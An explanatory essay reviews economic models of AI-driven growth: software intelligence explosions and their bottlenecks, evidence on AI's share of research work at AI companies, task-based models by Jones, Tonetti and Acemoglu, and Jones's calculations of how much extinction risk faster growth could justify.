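Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers. They calculate that the company's computers can generate roughly 10^13 tokens, or word fragments, a day. In a test of AI research skills, models used about 500,000 tokens on work that takes a person up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million, which they say could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. The estimate also assumes that an expert-level AI would cost no more to run than current models.

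Averaging Ho and Whitfill's results gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software quality raises its growth rate by about 31 per cent, so the next doubling takes 76 per cent as long. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is close to the recent pace, then after about a year and a half AI software would be improving ten times as fast as it does today. This assumes that λ and β stay the same and that nothing else limits research.

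The timing depends on the difference between λ and β, which historical growth rates alone can't determine. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, although growth economists usually expect researchers to duplicate some of one another's work. If λ were 0.5 and β were 0.36, the ratio of λ to β would be the same, but the tenfold acceleration would take nearly four years.

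Ord objects to the shape of the curve that Chan and colleagues calculate, in which software quality becomes infinite about two months after the tenfold acceleration. No one expects that to happen, and Ord argues that even a long approach to such a singularity is harder to achieve than the equations imply.

Part of his argument concerns the choice of equation. An equation that uses a power of A can produce exponential or hyperbolic growth, but nothing in between. If the growth rate rises with the logarithm of A instead, growth is double-exponential, and capabilities never become infinite. Past data may not show which equation will hold after AI has improved by several orders of magnitude.

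Ord also points out that each cycle of the loop takes time, because developers have to design, train and deploy a new system before it can help build its successor. He calls this the generation time. If it can't fall below three months, at most six generations fit into 18 months, and capabilities stay finite however much each generation improves on the last. A singularity would require the generation time to shrink towards zero.

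This limit could matter early. In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, the ninth doubling takes about two weeks, while a large training run can currently take three months or more. Developers might avoid waiting by repeatedly improving an existing model or by training new ones more efficiently, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either method can go.

It is also unclear whether more artificial researchers can make up for lower ability. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes efficiency (how much research AI produces per unit of computing power) from capability (the share of research tasks it can do at all). In the standard model, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT model. The paper calls this implausible. If the paper is right, the standard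 model overstates the value of running more copies of a mediocre system. Chan and colleagues note that the model may also understate the value of a more capable system, since a brilliant researcher may achieve things that no number of average researchers could.

### What could stop the loop

Tasks that AI can't do could hold back the rest of research, as Benjamin Jones (2025) emphasises. Even if AI could do every task, several other limits might remain.

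A researcher often needs the result of one experiment before designing the next. If this is the main constraint, λ and β may both be close to zero. The historical record doesn't rule this out. Technology growth would then have a ceiling, and AI would only help the economy reach it sooner. Trammell and Korinek reply that artificial researchers may divide work more easily than people can and that faster computers may shorten experiments. The ceiling could therefore rise as technology improves, but no one knows how quickly.

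AI researchers need computing power because they test new methods by training models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and only 10 per cent for final training runs. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied whether more research labour can make up for a shortage of computing power. Their results depend on whether experiments must grow along with the largest models. If they must, a fixed stock of chips rules out a software explosion. More efficient algorithms wouldn't help, because they would reduce the computing needed for an experiment of a given size but also make the largest models, and therefore the experiments, proportionally bigger.

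Researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and with more work they might learn to predict others. Developers may also have discovered methods that suit large models because they expected to keep buying more chips. With a fixed supply of chips, they would have had more reason to look for methods that work at a smaller scale. Cunningham and colleagues raise this possibility, which current data can't confirm or rule out.

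Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that, after 2028, the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even the present rate of AI progress. In mathematics and programming, developers get around this by having models attempt problems and learn from whether their answers are correct. The same approach partly suits AI research, because a computer can quickly measure whether a change makes a model cheaper to train. In biology, checking an answer may require a slow and expensive experiment.

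**Learning from economic activity.** Engineers improve a factory partly by running it, and companies learn what customers want by selling to them. If research needs this kind of information, even millions of brilliant AI researchers would have to wait for the economy to produce it. Research would then depend more on economic output than on computing power, and the much lower ratio for the whole economy would be more relevant than the high ratios for chips and software.

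A software explosion could still happen in areas where computers can check results. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities needed to improve algorithms from the broad abilities that raise economic output. In their model, the narrow abilities can accelerate on their own while the economy grows little faster than before. They think this is the more likely form of acceleration in the near term, although a breakthrough in narrow research, such as a model that learns from far fewer examples, might improve the broad abilities too.

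**Shrinking rewards for innovators.** An inventor earns extra profits only until someone else develops a better product. If AI speeds up research, each invention stays ahead for a shorter time, so investors have less reason to pay for it. Trammell and Korinek note that many models of this kind already treat capital as the only input to research and still don't predict explosive growth. In one model by Aghion, Jones and Jones, partly automating research lowers growth, because innovation has two stages and speeding up one shortens the monopoly that rewards success in the other.

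This limit comes from incentives, so it is weaker when people fund research for reasons other than near-term profit. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI companies get most of their money from outside investors rather than current revenue. A company can also benefit from a better model by using it in its own research, even if it never sells the model. But investors presumably expect profits eventually, so the limit doesn't disappear entirely.

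### Evidence from inside AI companies

AI already does a large share of the work in at least some AI companies. Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80 per cent of its approved code in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage in January 2025. Each engineer added about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic also estimates that AI completed 26 per cent of its research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from about 1 per cent early in the year.

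None of these figures measures how much faster research progresses. More code doesn't necessarily mean more discoveries. Anthropic also notes that it used its own models to produce the ratings behind the 26 per cent figure.

In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI didn't give the starting share in that statement, so the share could still be small. The figure also measures an input to research rather than the resulting progress. If AI use rises this much and progress speeds up only slightly, the returns to research are lower than they seemed. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

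Cunningham and colleagues try to calculate whether these gains are large enough for AI progress to keep accelerating on its own, without more human researchers or computing power being added from outside. They measure AI progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Tom Cunningham, the lead author, and one of his eight co-authors work at METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models.

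Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have the number of researchers and the amount of computing power they use. The ratio of efficiency growth to growth in these research inputs, which corresponds to λ/β and measures the returns to research, is therefore about 1. At that ratio, progress slows down unless research effort doubles each time algorithmic efficiency doubles.

On their figures, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the capabilities index. Those 4.5 points must therefore at least double research effort, which is about 15 per cent more effort per point.

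To see whether AI has reached this threshold, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with the more recent Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. When Sonnet was released, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. In a later survey, Anthropic staff estimated that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

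Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration, and they consider even the fourfold gain very likely an overestimate. The gain also applies to human labour, which is only one part of research effort. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain over the same 16 points would be only about 4 per cent per point.

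Their threshold is also uncertain. Some researchers estimate that algorithmic efficiency has been rising tenfold a year, counting all sources of progress. If research inputs only tripled, the returns to research would be about 2 and the threshold would fall to between 7 and 8 per cent, slightly below the 9 per cent from the Anthropic survey. However, research inputs may be growing faster than before, as OpenAI's 100-fold figure suggests, which would raise the threshold again.

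The gain from each point has also grown over time. Going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gains to keep rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Chan and colleagues, who cite an earlier version of this work, agree that AI has not yet reached the threshold but think newer systems are probably getting close.

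## The case that bottlenecks keep growth slow

Many economists who expect AI to improve quickly still expect modest growth for decades. They reason that production needs many kinds of work, so the work AI can't do will hold back output even if all other work becomes almost free. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that people have 100 million times as many transistors in their desktop computers as in the 1970s, but they are not 100 million times as productive. Someone still has to decide which matrix to invert, for example, even though a computer can invert it almost instantly.

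### How the slowest tasks limit output

Aghion and colleagues built this idea into a model in which output combines many tasks:

Y^((σ−1)/σ) = sum over all tasks of w_i · Y_i^((σ−1)/σ)

Y_i is the amount of task i that the economy performs, w_i is the weight of that task, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. This elasticity is lower than the one between capital and labour, because firms can switch whole tasks from people to machines when wages rise.

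If σ is below 1, the exponent is negative, so a task that becomes infinitely plentiful contributes zero to the sum. With σ at one half, the equation becomes

1/Y = sum over all tasks of w_i / Y_i

The same arithmetic applies to a journey. If a traveller could cover the first half of the distance instantly, their average speed would only double, because the second half would take as long as before.

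The equation also accounts for Baumol's shrinking sectors. With σ at one half, a task whose output grows tenfold relative to total output falls to a tenth of its former share of spending. Computers seem to fit this pattern. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that a chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Yet the share of American business income that goes to computers and related equipment fell from 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3.0 per cent in recent years.

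The model can also explain why a century of automation did not speed up growth. Suppose that machines take over a fixed fraction, a, of the remaining human tasks each year. Workers then concentrate on fewer tasks, and their effective number grows at the rate

a/(1 − σ)

If a is 1.7 per cent and σ is 0.3, effective labour grows by 2.4 per cent a year, even if people never get better at any task. The capital share can also stay constant, because machines take over new tasks while the tasks they already do get cheaper. Steady automation therefore produces steady growth, which it could not do in Zeira's earlier version of the task model.

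### What a free task is worth

Suppose AI makes some tasks free and unlimited while the economy performs the same amount of every other task. Before the change, the spending shares of all tasks add up to 1. Afterwards, the free tasks contribute nothing to the sum, which leaves

(new output / old output)^((σ−1)/σ) = 1 − share

where "share" is the fraction of spending that used to go to the free tasks. Solving for output gives

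new output / old output = (1 − share)^(−σ/(1−σ))

The table shows the factor by which output rises.

| Initial share of the free tasks | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 33% | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |

Software accounts for about 2 per cent of US GDP. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) between software and everything else is one half, infinite software would make Americans only about 2 per cent richer.

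For cognitive work as a whole, the gain in output depends much more on σ. In slides from January 2026, Jones and Tonetti assumed that cognitive labour earns a third of GDP and set σ at 0.5, so making it free raised output by 50 per cent. Two months later they set σ at 0.3, and the gain fell to under 20 per cent. *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a Conversable Economist post by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, reports the essay's estimate that replacing all cognitive labour would raise GDP by 19 per cent even if it makes up half of all inputs. That corresponds to a σ of 0.2 in the formula.

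Some evidence supports values this low. A meta-analysis by Gechert and colleagues puts the elasticity between capital and labour at about 0.3, and two other studies that Jones and Tonetti cite put it between 0.4 and 0.7. The elasticity between tasks should be lower than that between capital and labour, so 0.3 is a reasonable choice, but nobody has measured the elasticity between tasks directly.

The formula assumes that displaced workers stay idle. When cognitive and manual labour each earn a third of income and σ is 0.3, it gives a 19 per cent rise in output. The rise would be 48 per cent if every cognitive worker moved into manual work and did it as well as the people already there. Real workers would need time to retrain and might never be as good, but the formula still understates the eventual gain.

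Either way, the gain happens once. A 50 per cent rise spread over ten years adds about 4 percentage points to annual growth during that decade and nothing afterwards, unless AI also speeds up research or takes over more tasks.

### Acemoglu's estimate for the next decade

AI usually makes a task somewhat cheaper without making it free. When the savings are small, the productivity gain is roughly the share of the affected tasks multiplied by the cost saving, and σ hardly matters. Daron Acemoglu used this rule in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) to estimate AI's effect over ten years.

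He started from an estimate that AI could affect about 20 per cent of tasks, weighted by their economic value. He then assumed that firms could profitably use AI for about 23 per cent of those tasks within the decade, which leaves 4.6 per cent of all tasks. With an average cost saving of about 14.4 per cent, the result is

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 = 0.0066

or a rise in productivity of about 0.66 per cent over ten years. That is less than 0.1 percentage points a year.

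The estimate is the product of three uncertain numbers, so moderate changes to each can have a large combined effect. Doubling all three would raise the result eightfold, to about half a percentage point a year. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel (2024) questioned some of Acemoglu's empirical choices and, as Jones and Tonetti report, arrived at 0.7 percentage points a year.

Acemoglu's inputs are based on the AI of 2024 and earlier. His cost savings, for example, come from experiments in which people used early chatbots for tasks such as writing and customer support. The calculation is therefore a reasonable estimate of what those tools could do for the economy. It is much less useful for estimating the effect of systems that can carry out long projects alone or do most cognitive work, since both the share of tasks affected and the saving on each would be much larger.

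### What automation contributed after 1950

Jones and Tonetti study how much past growth came from automation over a longer period. They use official data on output, inputs and incomes in the US private business sector from 1950 to 2023. They also study agriculture over almost the same period, and computers, motor vehicles, retail trade and software from 1987 to 2017.

They want to explain total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of capital and labour can't account for. It grew by 1.2 per cent a year in the private business sector.

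Official statistics do not record which tasks machines perform, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research, a tool that searches for sources and writes reports. They asked it to list 100 to 150 essential tasks in a sector, all of which people could in principle do, and to estimate how far machines had taken over each one in different years. By its estimates, averaged across tasks, machines did 33 per cent of private business tasks in 1950, 55 per cent in 1975, 72 per cent in 2000 and 81 per cent in 2023. On average, machines took over about 1.7 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year.

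Jones and Tonetti also need an assumption about which tasks machines take over. They assume that newly automated tasks use at least as much labour, on average, as the tasks people still do. They base this on Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people are often easy for machines, and vice versa. For example, arithmetic takes people a lot of time but was among the first things computers could do, while walking is easy for people but hard for robots.

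With these pieces they can separate the improvement of machines from the improvement of people:

1. Effective labour grew by 2.3 per cent a year.
2. Automation alone explains about 1.7/(1 − 0.3) = 2.4 points of that growth.
3. At most −0.1 points remain for people getting better at their tasks and for all other sources of productivity growth, such as new products.
4. Total factor productivity nevertheless grew by 1.2 per cent, so the missing 1.3 points must come from better machines. Machines earned only 35 per cent of income, so they must have improved by about 1.3/0.35 = 3.7 points a year more than people did. (Without rounding, the gap is 3.6 points.)

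In all six sectors, this gap is at least 3 points a year. The statistics already adjust for rising education, so they show hardly any improvement in people. Jones and Tonetti doubt that, without a computer, a graduate today would write a much better essay than a graduate in 1950.

Replacing a worker with a machine adds nothing to productivity at first, because a firm switches when the two cost the same. The gain comes later, as the machine improves and the worker would not have. Jones and Tonetti measure this gain by calculating what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over another task. The tasks machines already did would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero. Productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would have been 87 per cent lower.

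That percentage assumes that inventors would have improved machines just as quickly if there had been fewer uses for them. It also depends on σ. The lost growth is 57 per cent if σ is 0.1 and 134 per cent if σ is 0.5, and in the second case productivity would have fallen.

The larger weakness is the measurement of automation. If machines took over tasks at half the rate Deep Research estimated, the gap between machines and people in private business shrinks from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, and in software it becomes negative. Jones and Tonetti call the measurement "heroic" and plan to repeat it many times to see how much the answers vary.

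### Two simulations of the future

Jones and Tonetti then use these results to model future growth. In their model, the economy spends a constant share of output on research, with λ = 1 and β = 3, and the resulting ideas improve machines much faster than people. As machines improve, it becomes profitable to use them for more tasks, including research, which leads to still more ideas.

In the first simulation, machines keep improving at the pace of the private business sector. Growth rises from 2 per cent a year to only about 2.5 per cent, by 2075 according to the paper's introduction but apparently by around 2060 in the simulation itself. Income per person in 2060 is 13 per cent higher than it would be with constant growth.

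The second simulation assumes that all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, which improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth starts at 4.2 per cent, passes 6 per cent after ten years and approaches 10 per cent after twenty. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless people must always perform some essential tasks.

This simulation starts in 2020 with growth at twice its usual rate, which did not happen, so it is better to read 2060 as about 40 years after all machines begin to improve like computers.

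The authors warn that their numbers are preliminary, and several have already changed. The May 2026 figures come from slides that Jones presented under the same title as his essay.

| Result | January 2026 | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between tasks (σ) | 0.5 | 0.3 | – |
| Annual gap between machines and people, private business | 6.2 points | 3.6 points | – |
| Productivity growth lost by freezing automation in 1950 | 134% | 87% | – |
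| Extra income in 2040 and 2060 if the past continues | 4% and 19% | 3% and 13% | 4% and 15% |
| Growth in 2040 if all machines improve like computers | – | 9.6% | 13.0% |

The results for the next few decades barely changed between versions, but the long-run results changed a lot. In the March version, a 1 per cent rise in total output eventually raises output per person by 0.95 per cent, through more ideas and more automation. With population growing by 1 per cent a year, this feedback leads to long-run growth of 0.95/(1 − 0.95), or 19 per cent a year, though only after a very long time. A feedback of 0.9 would give 9 per cent. In the January version the feedback was 1.4, strong enough for growth to explode. A modest revision of σ can thus determine whether growth eventually explodes or settles at a fast rate.

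Those results are for a baseline in which people always do some tasks but the fraction shrinks towards zero. Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which machines eventually do everything and one in which people keep 3 per cent of tasks forever. If past trends continue, all three economies look the same for about 75 years. After that, growth explodes in the fully automated economy. In the economy where people keep 3 per cent of tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5 per cent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve.

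### Bottlenecks inside research

The argument for a software explosion depends on AI greatly increasing research effort. Benjamin Jones (2025) applies the cost-share reasoning to research and suggests that bottlenecks there could also limit AI's effect on growth.

Suppose AI does for free the tasks that make up half the cost of research. If σ is one half, research effort doubles under the free-task formula. If technology was growing by 1 per cent a year and λ is 1, its growth rate first doubles to 2 per cent, then gradually returns to its old path as ideas become harder to find. With β at 3, technology ends up 26 per cent more advanced than it would have been. If σ is 0.3 instead, research effort rises by only 35 per cent and the lasting gain is about 10 per cent.

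The same limit applies to the millions of virtual researchers that an AI company could run. If they can do 90 per cent of research, measured by cost, and σ is one half, even an unlimited number of them would raise research effort only tenfold. Moving human researchers to the remaining 10 per cent would raise that limit, to as much as a hundredfold if research needed only labour and people were equally good at every task. But some of the remaining cost would be for experiments, which a company can't speed up by reassigning its staff.

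A tenfold rise in effort would still be a dramatic change for a research field. Such bottlenecks therefore allow a burst of rapid progress, but they keep it from reinforcing itself indefinitely unless AI continues to take over the remaining tasks.

### Whether slow automation is an assumption

Economists can expect AI to improve and still expect slow growth. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it will arrive. Critics of Jones and Tonetti question whether past data can show what those economic effects would be.

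Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, accepts their work as an account of past automation but says the model contains little about AI. In the model, new ideas improve machines at all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas companies have strong reasons to direct their research at their bottlenecks. The model also has no separate feedback loop in which AI improves AI. It keeps λ and β at their historical values, although AI might help scientists combine earlier work or choose better experiments.

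Coey's objection about bottlenecks is weaker than it looks. Companies also had an incentive to remove bottlenecks in the past, so the historical automation rate of 1.7 per cent a year already reflects their efforts. The objection would change the result only if AI made such efforts more successful than before.

Coey also proposes adding "digital workers" whose numbers grow with investment in AI. They would speed up growth only if they could do the tasks that now need people, so their effect depends on how fast automation can proceed. Finally, he suggests that AI might help people do bottleneck tasks without replacing them. People could then improve much faster than the 0.5 per cent a year that Jones and Tonetti assume, a number they chose by judgement. Coey acknowledges that proposing such changes is much easier than building a model with them.

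Bayesian Investor, a blogger who responded to the paper in July 2026, goes further and expects growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040. He thinks robots able to do general physical work as well as a typical person will arrive around 2030. Most earlier machines could do only one job, so each new task needed its own invention. A machine that can learn many tasks would break that pattern, and this change would not appear in the historical data, which end between 2017 and 2023.

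He cites as evidence the rapid rise in the length of tasks that AI can complete in METR's tests, and robots that have learned delicate movements. But METR's tests mainly cover software and other computer work, so his claim that the trend carries over to physical work is a forecast. A robot that performs well in a laboratory may also be too expensive or unreliable for a building site. Jones gives self-driving cars as a warning, because their development has taken more than 20 years since a famous 2005 competition for driverless vehicles.

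The critics are right, though, that the model's pace of automation depends on an assumption. Jones and Tonetti estimate how hard each task is to automate by fitting a curve to data for 1950, 1975, 2000 and 2023, then extend it to the tasks that people still do. The curve has a long tail of tasks at which machines are very bad. In the computer-industry simulation, machines improve faster, but the curve keeps the same shape. Growth speeds up in the model without Jones and Tonetti assuming that it will, but the model can't show whether the last tasks will be as hard to automate as the curve implies.

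At 1.7 per cent a year, machines need about 40 years to take over half of the remaining human tasks. The equation for effective labour implies that if AI and robots took over half of them every five years instead, effective labour would grow by about 20 per cent a year with σ at 0.3, 17 per cent with σ at 0.2 and 28 per cent with σ at 0.5. Output could grow that fast too if investment kept up. Growth can therefore be explosive even when tasks are poor substitutes for one another. In Davidson and colleagues' model of research, bottlenecks likewise do not prevent explosive growth if AI takes over tasks fast enough.

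### What happens when no human task is left

Both sides agree that once machines can do every essential task, the economy becomes one in which machines make more machines. Aghion and colleagues noted that growth could explode in this case, and it does in Jones and Tonetti's simulations. Bayesian Investor expects different bottlenecks after that point, such as a shortage of energy.

They disagree about how long the last tasks will take to automate, and whether some will always require people. If machines became infinitely productive at 95 per cent of tasks but could never do the rest, output would rise 3.6-fold with σ at 0.3 and 20-fold with σ at 0.5. After that, output could grow only as fast as people improved at the remaining 5 per cent.

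Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some tasks for at least several decades. Their examples include comforting a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and playing professional sport. Bayesian Investor replies that people may keep some of these jobs without slowing the rest of the economy. If electricians can't keep up, nobody can open new factories, but a shortage of professional footballers wouldn't stop anyone from building a factory. In Restrepo's terms, football would be accessory work. Jones and Tonetti's model has no such category. Every task in it is essential, so any task that stays with people eventually limits growth.

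## How much extinction risk faster growth could justify

*The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024) addresses the Oppenheimer question by calculating how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for faster growth. It was released as a working paper in November 2023 and published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in December 2024. In one of its two models, society chooses how long to run a dangerous AI, and in the other it decides once and for all whether to adopt it. Both models treat society as a single decision-maker that seeks to maximize its members' total wellbeing.

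### Choosing how long to run the AI

When society chooses the running time, AI raises consumption at a rate g for as long as it runs, and each year of use brings a probability δ of extinction. After T years of use, consumption per person is

c = c₀·e^(gT)

and the probability that humanity has survived is e^(−δT). To keep the problem simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and all the danger arrive at the moment of choice. Survivors then consume c forever, with no further growth.

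He counts being dead as zero, so expected utility is the chance of survival multiplied by the utility of the survivors:

e^(−δT) · u(c)

Running the AI a little longer has a cost and a benefit. It adds a probability δ of losing everything, which costs δ·u(c). It also raises consumption by a fraction g, which is worth g·c·u′(c). Society should keep going until the two are equal. Dividing both by δ·c·u′(c) then gives

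v(c) = u(c)/(c·u′(c)) = g/δ

The rule is therefore to run the AI until v, the value of a year of life, reaches g/δ years of consumption. Neither the population size nor the discount rate affects the rule, because the same people would enjoy the growth or lose their lives, and both effects last forever.

If AI brings growth of 10 per cent a year and a yearly extinction risk of 1 per cent, g/δ is 10. In the United States today, v, the value of a year of life relative to consumption, is about 6. One more year of AI would give an average American 10 per cent more consumption, but also a 1 per cent chance of losing a life worth six times that consumption. The expected loss is equivalent to 6 per cent of consumption, which is less than the gain, so the year is worth the risk. As people get richer, v rises, and they should stop using AI when v reaches 10.

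How much richer they get before that point depends on γ, the curvature of utility. With logarithmic utility (γ = 1), v rises by 1 each time consumption grows 2.7-fold, so going from 6 to 10 takes a 55-fold rise in consumption. With γ = 2 and today's consumption set to 1, v = 7c − 1, where c is consumption, so v reaches 10 when consumption is only 11/7, or about 1.57. The table shows the best choice in each case.

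| Curvature (γ) | Years of use, δ = 1% | Consumption afterwards (today = 1) | Total risk of extinction | Years of use, δ = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 40 | 55 | 33% | 0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% | 0 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% | 0 |

A society with logarithmic utility would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction for a gain in living standards about as large as today's gap between the United States and the least developed countries. A society with γ at 2 would stop using AI after less than five years.

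If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, g/δ is 5. The value of a year of life, v, is already 6, so society should not run the AI at all. Running it is worthwhile only if the yearly risk is below 10/6, or about 1.7 per cent. This limit is the same in every row because Jones adjusts each utility function so that v equals 6 today.

He calls the risk figures "completely made up" and thinks the range of uncertainty surely includes both 1 and 2 per cent. With logarithmic utility, the best choice is therefore to use AI for forty years if the risk is 1 per cent, but not at all if it is 2 per cent.

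Under logarithmic utility, making the AI safer can also make extinction more likely, because society would use it for much longer. If the yearly risk fell from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, society would run the AI for 140 years instead of 40, and the total risk would rise from 33 to 50 per cent. With γ at 2, the total risk that society accepts never exceeds about 5.4 per cent, whatever the growth rate and the yearly risk.

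The model overstates the case for AI because it assumes the economy doesn't grow without it. In *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs*, Tom Houlden (2024) adds growth of 2 per cent a year whenever the AI is off, and spreads the growth and the danger from AI over time. With nearly logarithmic utility (γ = 1.01) and a yearly risk of 1 per cent, the best length of time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15. In the same set-up with γ = 2 and a discount rate of 2 per cent, the expected loss from the first year of use is about 1.6 times the gain, so society should leave the AI off.

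### Rich and poor, cautious and bold

An extra dollar is worth more to a poor person, so Jones expects poorer people and countries to accept more risk for the same growth. With γ at 2, someone who consumes half the American average has a v of 2.5 and would accept a yearly risk of up to 4 per cent for 10 per cent growth. Someone who consumes twice the average would accept less than 0.8 per cent.

The formula doesn't work for much lower incomes. At a seventh of average American consumption, or about $5,700 a year, it gives a utility of zero, meaning that life is no better than death. Many people live on less than that and clearly want to go on living. The economist Sherwin Rosen argued that v may never fall below 1, because people would give up all their consumption to stay alive, since the dead can't consume anything. With γ at 2, the formula puts v below 1 once consumption falls below about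 $11,400 a year. Poorer countries may well be willing to accept more risk, but the model doesn't give a believable figure for how much more.

People with the same income can also differ in their tolerance for risk. In an interview for *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* (2024), published by the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, Jones said the entrepreneurs who design AI may be more willing to gamble than the average person. If their utility is close to logarithmic and most people's is not, they would keep an AI running for decades when most people would want to turn it off within a few years.

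### Deciding once and for all

In the other model, society makes a single yes-or-no decision. If it adopts AI, everyone dies immediately with probability δ, which is now a one-time risk. If people survive, they get faster growth permanently. If society refuses, consumption keeps growing by 2 per cent a year. Instead of guessing the risk, Jones calculates the highest risk at which adoption is still worthwhile:

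δ* = 1 − (welfare without AI) / (welfare with AI if everyone survives)

Welfare is the sum of everyone's utility over time, with later years counting for less. The effective discount rate is

r = ρ − b + m

where ρ is the rate at which society discounts the future, b is the birth rate and m is the death rate. Births raise the weight of later years because more people are alive to enjoy them, and deaths lower it. Jones sets ρ − b at 1 per cent and m at 1 per cent, which makes r equal to 2 per cent. A death rate of 1 per cent at every age means a life expectancy of 100 years.

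With γ at 2, the utility of a year is 7 − 1/c. It is 6 today and can never exceed 7. The cutoff for a singularity, in which everyone has infinite consumption from the first day, then takes three steps:

1. With infinite consumption, utility is 7 every year. Discounted at 2 per cent, that adds up to 7/0.02 = 350.
2. Without AI, utility falls short of 7 by 1/c. This shortfall shrinks by 2 per cent a year as people get richer, and discounting takes off another 2 per cent, so it adds up to 1/0.04 = 25. Welfare is 350 − 25 = 325.
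3. The cutoff is 1 − 325/350, or 7.1 per cent.

For any γ above 1, the cutoff for a singularity is

δ* = 1/(1 + (γ − 1)·v) × 1/(1 + (γ − 1)·g₀/r)

where g₀ is growth without AI. With γ at 2, this is 1/7 × 1/2. The one seventh is the part of the maximum utility that people don't have yet. The one half appears because ordinary growth would in time deliver half of the remaining gain anyway, after discounting.

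A society with γ at 2 should refuse infinite wealth if it came with an 8 per cent chance of extinction. If AI instead raises growth to 10 per cent, the shortfall totals 1/(0.02 + 0.10), or 8.3. Welfare is then 341.7, and the cutoff for extinction risk is 4.9 per cent.

The next table applies the same equation to other growth rates. The last two rows are Jones's own cases.

| Growth with AI | Cutoff, γ = 1.01 | Cutoff, γ = 2 | Cutoff, γ = 3 |
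|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 3.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| 5% | 17% | 3.2% | 1.3% |
| 30% | 63% | 6.3% | 2.3% |
| 10% | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |

The dispute over bottlenecks matters a great deal at the top of this table. If AI only raises growth to 2.5 per cent, as in Jones and Tonetti's simulation based on past automation, the faster growth can't justify even a 1 per cent risk when γ is 2. The dispute over whether 10 per cent growth could turn into a singularity matters much less, since it changes the cutoff by only about 2 percentage points.

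Any given increase in growth justifies much more extinction risk when utility is nearly logarithmic. If γ is 1 or less, infinite consumption brings infinite utility, so society should accept any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that many economists use values above 1. The choice of γ is partly an ethical question, and no other number in the model has a larger effect when AI brings only higher consumption.

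### Why infinite wealth adds so little

When γ is above 1, utility has a ceiling, and the average American is already close to it. With γ at 2, each doubling of consumption halves the remaining gap, so ten doublings, which raise consumption to about 1,000 times today's level, close nearly all of it.

In the *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* slides, which summarise the published article, Jones (2025) argues in everyday terms that people need more years to enjoy the high living standards they already have, rather than a fourth flat-screen television or a third iPhone.

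This argument assumes that AI brings more of the things people can already buy. Houlden cites Philip Trammell's objection that new products can raise the ceiling. Someone with unlimited wealth a thousand years ago could not have bought antibiotics or a telephone call. A ceiling based on today's products may therefore be too low for an economy with many new inventions.

Even a modest rise in the ceiling would matter. If AI brought a singularity and raised the ceiling by 10 per cent, from 7 to 7.7, the cutoff at γ = 2 would go from 7.1 to 15.6 per cent. (This assumes that the ceiling would stay at 7 without AI. Ordinary research also creates new products, so the true difference would be smaller.)

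### Longer lives

An AI that can raise growth to 10 per cent might also cure cancer and heart disease. Jones models this by halving the death rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent a year, which doubles life expectancy to 200 years. In the working paper, this raises the cutoff at γ = 2 from 4.9 to 29.0 per cent for fast growth, and from 7.1 to 30.4 per cent for a singularity. At γ = 3, the cutoff for fast growth rises from 1.9 to 26.5 per cent.

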